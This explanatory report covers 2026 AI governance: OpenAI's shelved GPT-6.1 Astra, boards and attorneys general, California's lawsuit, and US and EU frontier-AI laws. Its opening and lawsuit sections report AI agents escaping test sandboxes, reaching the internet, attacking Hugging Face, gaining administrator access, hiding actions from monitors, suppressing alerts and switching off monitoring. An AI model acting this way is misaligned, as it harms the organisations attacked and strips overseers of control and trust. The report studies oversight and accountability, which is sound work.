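OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during a second training pause. On 20 September a different research model had got around its internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff took far longer than the 30-minute response time OpenAI had announced in August. Monitoring had improved since July, when agents spent days on the internet unnoticed, but staff were still slow to respond.

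OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them and using them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of the improved sandboxes. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. In a statement published in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is fairly modest because it covers only trivial exploits, and agents had already shown they could do far more difficult things.

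METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

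*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI made both models available to paying ChatGPT users and developers on 17 November. Both have a Critical rating for cyberattacks, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These measures may catch or limit bad behaviour, but they do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the shelved model at staying within its limits and reporting honestly on its work.

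GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI's own researchers can use this ability before any customer does.

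## Boards, shareholders and attorneys general

A chief executive answers to a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to approve a launch. In most companies the shareholders elect the board, so the directors have much the same reasons to want a release as the chief executive does. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to avoid this by giving power over the board to people who don't profit from sales. OpenAI relies on a nonprofit foundation, which two state attorneys general supervise, and Anthropic relies on a trust.

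### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the for-profit subsidiary it later created. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

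The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff, many of whom expected to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk. Firing someone is also a clumsy way to settle an argument about one model. Directors who can stop a single launch without firing anyone are less likely to provoke a staff revolt.

OpenAI moved toward that narrower power in stages. In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations to the full board. That September the company made the committee independent, under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The other members were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to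 keep his seat after voting to dismiss Altman.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Altman's removal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI needed the attorneys general to accept this plan, because a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose and state attorneys general enforce that rule on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

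Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could therefore complicate or stop the deal. They pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and in 2025 it agreed. That September, after several deaths linked to ChatGPT, they wrote that the company and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. Bonta did not claim to know the remedy, saying "We leave it to them for the how" in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025).

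The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint its directors. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions that bear directly on releases:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
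- On safety and security questions, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.
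- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the foundation's board alone.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) adds a contract between the foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety. The committee could already halt a release, but OpenAI has now promised the attorney general that the committee will keep that power. OpenAI must warn him before it materially changes the committee's authority, and he can take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court.

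The attorney general did not get a veto of his own, but OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors or a move out of California. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review those changes, and his office can meet senior managers every quarter. Nothing in the memorandum requires OpenAI to notify him of a release or show him test results, so he might first learn of a dangerous model from the news.

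Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had urged officials to block the restructuring, still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) nevertheless called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, mainly because of the committee's power and the mission-only rule. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told reporters that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

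Weissman's claim doesn't account for 2023, when the nonprofit's board did try to impose its will, though the way that attempt ended gives little support to his opponents. A more specific problem is that the two boards had almost the same members. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley pointed out that Kolter was the only person to serve solely on the foundation's board. The foundation can dismiss the directors of the business, but in 2025 this would have required most of the foundation's directors to remove themselves from the business's board.

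The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, expects him to strengthen the committee's work, according to the OpenAI Foundation. If Christiano does not also join the company's board, he will be the foundation's second director with no duties to the business. He would also bring the technical knowledge to question a test result, which a lawyer or general would find difficult.

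### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

No public account shows the committee halting a release. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit ranges from models that could help make weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

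GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September 2026, is the most likely case. But OpenAI's head of safety systems told CBS News that the company itself decided the model did not meet its bar, and she did not mention the committee. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's leaders determined whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and the committee oversaw them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also describes the committee as overseeing safety determinations.

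An unused veto can still affect decisions. Managers who expect the committee to refuse a model may delay it themselves, and the committee may privately ask for another safeguard and get it. But the veto would also go unused if the committee approved whatever management proposed. OpenAI could let outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often the committee had asked for changes or delays, without revealing anything dangerous about the models.

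The committee also has little obvious power to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It can halt the release of "models or AI systems", but the attack came from an internal test that included a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. The committee does oversee safety practices during development and has a contractual right to approve them, but its part-time directors can't approve each test.

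### What a public benefit corporation must weigh

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The directors may therefore give up profit to protect the public, even if shareholders never recover it.

The law lets directors decide how much weight to give each interest. A court will generally accept their decision if they were informed and had no personal conflict, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Delaying a model for six months and releasing it the same day could both pass this test. An ordinary company's directors also have wide discretion, and can delay a product because an accident would hurt the business. The special status matters most when the damage would fall on outsiders and the company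 would never pay for it.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to hold 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2 percent would be $20 billion, so a stock-market listing greatly increases the number of investors who could sue. A hospital that suffered an attack could not sue under this duty, and the investors who can may want to argue that the directors were too cautious.

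On safety, OpenAI's mission-only rule is stricter than the standard duty. If a three-month delay would cost $3 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors may weigh that loss against the danger, while OpenAI's directors must disregard the loss to stockholders. But a mission to benefit all of humanity allows other arguments for release. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have written that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A director who sincerely believes this could vote to release a model quickly without mentioning money. The director could also argue that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead, which requires revenue.

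### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general had no restructuring to negotiate. Its main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that a special class of shares would let the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

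The trust's influence over a release is mostly indirect. The trustees can choose directors who care about safety, and those directors can overrule the chief executive or replace him. That takes time and might set off a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board. The trust's newer powers over Anthropic's Risk Reports are more specific, but it has no published equivalent of the OpenAI committee's power to halt a particular model.

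Stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023. Anthropic justified the provisions by saying that the trust was experimental, and it planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained power. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, partly because Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove their powers may hesitate to use them against stockholders' interests, even without a threat.

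Critics can also object to the choice of Kreps and Hastings as directors, since they know how to run large companies but are not specialists in AI safety. That is a fair concern if the board has to judge test results itself, though experienced executives may be better than specialists at noticing when a chief executive is telling them only what he wants them to hear.

### Going public

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and has since raised $81 billion in a share offering. The prospectus sets out the duty to balance, so buyers will find it hard to complain that Anthropic didn't warn them it might put safety before their returns.

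The duty to balance competes with much firmer obligations. Anthropic has about $900 billion of spending commitments, and a supplier can sue over an unpaid bill, but nobody has a comparable claim to an extra month of safety testing. Executives at a listed company also see its share price every day and often own shares, so they will quickly feel the effect of a delayed model.

A stock market listing does add one useful legal pressure, because shareholders can sue a company whose misleading statements cost them money. Exaggerating safeguards to investors is therefore riskier than exaggerating them in a blog post. Lawyers usually respond by adding warnings, and Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of them. Such warnings protect a company whether or not it does anything about the dangers.

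OpenAI's plans are less definite. The restructuring made it easier to sell shares to the public, but in November 2026 reporters were still getting its quarterly revenue from an interview and unnamed sources, which suggests that it had not published a prospectus. Buyers of OpenAI stock would have no say in appointing the directors unless the foundation gave up its special shares or agreed to new voting rights. They would still affect how much money the company could raise, and at what share price.

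Some campaigners want Bonta to act before an IPO, or first sale of shares to the public. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, part of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, argued in a press release from the Economic Security Project that he should "revisit his agreement" now that an IPO was approaching. Neither side can end the agreement alone. But Bonta's decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he might have grounds to reopen the matter if the company turned out to have left out something important.

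### California's lawsuit

Bonta did sue on 16 November 2026, but on different grounds. He had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and soon afterwards served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that companies have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after he sued.

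The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the business, OpenAI Group, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose oversight the state had accepted as a safeguard a year earlier. The state sued under two older, more general laws, not for breach of the 2025 agreement.

California is suing OpenAI partly under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it knew its safeguards were inadequate and broke its own internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over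 Alleged Safety Failures*.

The other ground is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Local governments in the state used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint, who agreed to pay $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. California's claim may be harder to prove, because lead was already in people's homes, while here the state has to persuade a court that attacks on a limited number of organisations endanger internet users in general.

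The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. The state blames a company culture that it says puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety. The complaint also mentions attacks on code databases and foreign government databases of health information, and an incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

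OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation, and told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but the two sides already agree on some of the facts:

| The state's claim | What OpenAI has said |
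|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits this |
| OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks | It has published an account of several missed warnings |
| It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state attributes the figure to OpenAI, which stresses that it knows of no other incident as severe |
| It misled the public about its safeguards | It describes its response since the attack as extensive and transparent |
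| Its culture puts growth before safety | It says it takes misaligned behaviour by models seriously |
| It obstructed the investigation | It denies this |

In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The others may not have been similar attacks. OpenAI reported the incidents as losses of control, a term that could also cover an agent opening a website it should not have visited. The public does not know how serious most of them were or how many tests OpenAI ran. Even so, 80 failures are too many to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a freak accident.

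The alleged obstruction affects the rest of the case because the best evidence about OpenAI's culture would be internal messages in which managers discussed whether to stop the tests. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it briefed officials repeatedly. Both claims could be true, because a company chooses what to disclose in a briefing and can leave out documents it doesn't want to share, which a subpoena is meant to obtain.

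### What the state could win

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes at its November run rate. If the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but the profits from careless model testing would be difficult to calculate.

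Court orders could matter more than money. The suit could force OpenAI to add monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would govern OpenAI's internal work before any release, whereas the committee's power is to halt a release. OpenAI has already adopted some of these measures voluntarily, and an order would make it harder to drop them when they became expensive.

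Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might also produce "a fuller accounting" of events through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial. OpenAI might well pay a large sum to keep its internal messages private, and the state might accept it to avoid years of litigation.

The lawsuit could also make companies less candid. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Executives at other companies may conclude that they should publish less. A state can hardly ignore public evidence for that reason, but it could be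 more lenient with companies that report problems fully and promptly.

### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing gives his objection some support. In September Bonta said his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap, but so far he has sued only OpenAI.

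Bonta has reason to start with OpenAI, since hundreds of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and staff missed several chances to stop them. The company isn't excused because others have the same problem. Still, if the state wins and only OpenAI has to pay for better monitoring, rivals with the same fault will gain an advantage. Bonta would have to hold them to the same standard to avoid this.

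California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 agreement includes promises about jobs and about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state. The lawsuit shows that Bonta is willing to act despite this dependence, but his successors may find it harder to seek an order that would slow one of the state's largest sources of money.

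### Acting before the harm

The attorneys general had the most influence before any harm at Hugging Face, when OpenAI wanted something from them. They used charity law to obtain conditions on how the company makes decisions, which was possible only because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That opportunity is mostly gone, and it never existed at Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Consumer and nuisance law apply to all these companies, but officials usually need a misleading statement or a specific danger before they can go to court. People with private claims can sue too. On 29 September, seven weeks before California sued, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Florida's earlier suit over ChatGPT's safety also named Altman as a defendant (Fortune, 2026), and a chief executive may take a threat to his own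 money more seriously than a fine on the company.

All of these cases take time, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, but Myrow warned that federal investigations can take years. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. By the time a judge decides whether OpenAI's tests in July 2026 were lawful, the company will probably have replaced every model involved.

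## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU allow

California sued OpenAI under laws that long predate frontier models. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since written laws specifically for these models. The three state laws mostly make companies publish and report information. Of the four, only the EU's AI Act lets an official take a model off the market.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
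|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **What they publish** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by its release | Same | Same | A summary of training content; risk documents go to officials |
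| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours for most incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Yearly | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| **Can an official delay, restrict or recall a model?** | No | No | No | Restrict, withdraw or recall, after release |
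| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no such ban. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers under SB 53: publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send the state's emergency office assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

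Like California's legislature, New York's first voted to ban releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban and replaced the text with one close to California's disclosure law. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

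Disclosure can still bind a company to some extent. Under the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause under this rule, because it announced the change and explained it at length. It would have broken the law only if it had ignored the pledge before withdrawing it. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a company to make few promises and word them loosely, even though the law is supposed to make safety commitments more reliable.

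The rule on timing is firmer. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, no later than it releases the model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro came out today and passed the computing threshold, Google could not lawfully wait three weeks to publish its safety report. Calling the model "experimental" would probably not exempt it. New York's definition of deployment excludes models that a company shares mainly so that others can develop or evaluate them, and releasing a model to millions of app users hardly fits that exception. However, the developer can still publish the report at the same time as it releases the model.

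The laws do less about accidents. In New York, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts when a "catastrophic risk" materialises, which takes more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. California's definitions are nearly identical. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone or done damage on that scale when they broke into Hugging Face. Unless their evasions amounted to deception of this kind, OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

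Large developers must also send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York exempts these summaries and the incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. From 2028, the state's new AI office will give the governor and legislators anonymised totals each year. Officials will therefore know more than the public, but if a summary alarms them, they can do little except pass it to another authority.

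New York bars large developers from building, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs of an office run by the Department of Financial Services. This is a little like a licence, but the items listed for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. AI Law Wiki gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, an amount OpenAI earns in less than a second. The department has broad power to make rules and could ask for more information.

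### Audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Companies must report incidents to both the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, who can sue (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

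A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company that follows a weak framework to the letter should pass. The audit is more likely to catch a company that has good rules on paper but ignores them, a failure outsiders currently have almost no way to detect.

Two California bills deal with who should do this checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some claims for injury. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors for misconduct. A defence in court could be worth far more to a company than avoiding a $1 million penalty, so SB 813 might attract developers that a fine would not persuade. However, developers could seek out the most lenient certifier.

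### Protection for employees who speak up

In their 2024 open letter, OpenAI employees complained that whistleblower law mainly protected people who report illegal acts. California's SB 53 partly fixes this in a new chapter of the state's Labor Code. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it, even if the company has broken no law. They can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them.

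Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues need only show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

The protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on general employment law. It does not cover talking to a journalist, which the letter had called on companies to tolerate as a last resort. The testers who distrusted GPT-4o's April 2025 update could not have used it either, because flattery does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

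Illinois's frontier AI law has its own rules on internal whistleblower reports, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the law's distinctive features. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU's AI Act extends the general EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act's computing threshold is a tenth of the states', and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it covers smaller developers. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send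 their safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. They also send a report on a model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market.

The Commission has a series of increasingly strong powers. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although these are requests, the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for ignoring one. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

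This procedure is much clearer than the one the US government used against Claude Fable 5. A developer knows which body decides and on what legal basis, and has a right to be heard. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission will usually act after customers have started using it. Article 93 also refers to models on the market, so it would be hard to use against a dangerous test inside a company.

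### Fines against revenue

The state penalties are tiny compared with what the largest companies earn. The table shows how long a company would take to earn each penalty at three run rates: OpenAI's in November 2026, a round figure of $65 billion, and Anthropic's at the end of October.

| Penalty | At $50 billion a year | At $65 billion | At $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
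| $3 million | 32 minutes | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 3 percent of turnover | 11 days ($1.5 billion) | 11 days ($1.95 billion) | 11 days ($2.4 billion) |

The last row slightly overstates the EU fine, because the Commission must calculate the maximum from turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the largest possible fine is 1 percent of its current revenue, or less than four days' revenue.

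Whether a fine deters a company depends on how it compares with the gain from releasing early. OpenAI's shortfall in the autumn of 2026 was about $1 billion a month. If a month's delay costs that much, a company that considered only money would release early even if it were certain to pay a $1 million penalty. A $1.5 billion fine could deter it, but only if it thought the chance of paying in full was at least two in three.

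A violation can still cost a company far more than the fine. New York's act adds to the duties in other laws, so the same false statement about a model's safety could also lead to a consumer-protection case or, at a listed company, a shareholders' suit. The act gives private citizens no right to sue, but a court ruling that a company broke its own framework would be useful evidence for an injured customer suing on other grounds. Customers might also leave. But these costs depend on people finding out about the violation, and the laws keep incident reports and internal risk summaries largely out of public view.

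### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027. In an early dispute over California's SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as High risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that, at that risk level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied this and said its framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Ambiguity in a framework can therefore let a company defend itself by choosing the less demanding reading.

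When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI that November, he relied on unfair competition and nuisance law, perhaps partly because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk seems closer to covering OpenAI's alleged false assurances about its testing, but the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

The Commission began in August 2026 with requests for information, the mildest of its powers. A company that gives a misleading answer faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores a recall. The answers can help the Commission decide which models to evaluate.

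### Why there is no federal law

Congress has passed no comparable law, and the executive order of June 2026 asks companies only for voluntary cooperation. In September two senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed requiring every advanced model on sale to have a kill switch controlled by the company rather than the government. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the bill on 16 September. He argued that such an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

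The second, more ambitious attempt came on 29 September, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That would give officials time to raise concerns before launch, which none of the state laws does.

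Cruz's objection stopped the shortcut, and the Senate never voted on the bill itself. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". By then, his own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a safety bill had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Warner told Reuters he thought Cruz and Klobuchar's bill relied too much on reports after an incident (*'I'm not a doomer'*).

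Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but it has repeatedly failed to agree to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried an executive order that put states' broadband funding at risk, Government Technology reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine pre-emption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

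For frontier safety, the patchwork of state laws is smaller than Cruz's phrase suggests. The three states use what Davis Wright Tremaine call "the same core regulatory template", and differ mainly in their deadlines and in the Illinois audit. Companies would still reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but states can reduce duplication themselves. New York's office, for example, may let a developer meet the state's incident rule by following an equivalent or stricter federal one. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, OpenAI now favours "reverse federalism", in which Congress builds on the state laws. A federal law modelled on Illinois's would extend audits to the whole country, but one that replaced the state laws with voluntary promises would leave Americans with less protection than they have now.

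The elections of November 2026 improved the chances of a federal AI law but did not settle its contents. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That leaves them four votes short of ending a filibuster and far short of overriding a presidential veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no clear consensus in early December on the core ideas for a bill, and no agreement on pre-empting state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will sit in the new House.

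### Should an official be able to block a model?

Several pending bills would give an official this power. Under Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

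Supporters of orders to stop a release can argue that such orders work however large the profit from releasing early, while a fine comes after the harm and has to be enormous to outweigh that profit. Senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before their share price.

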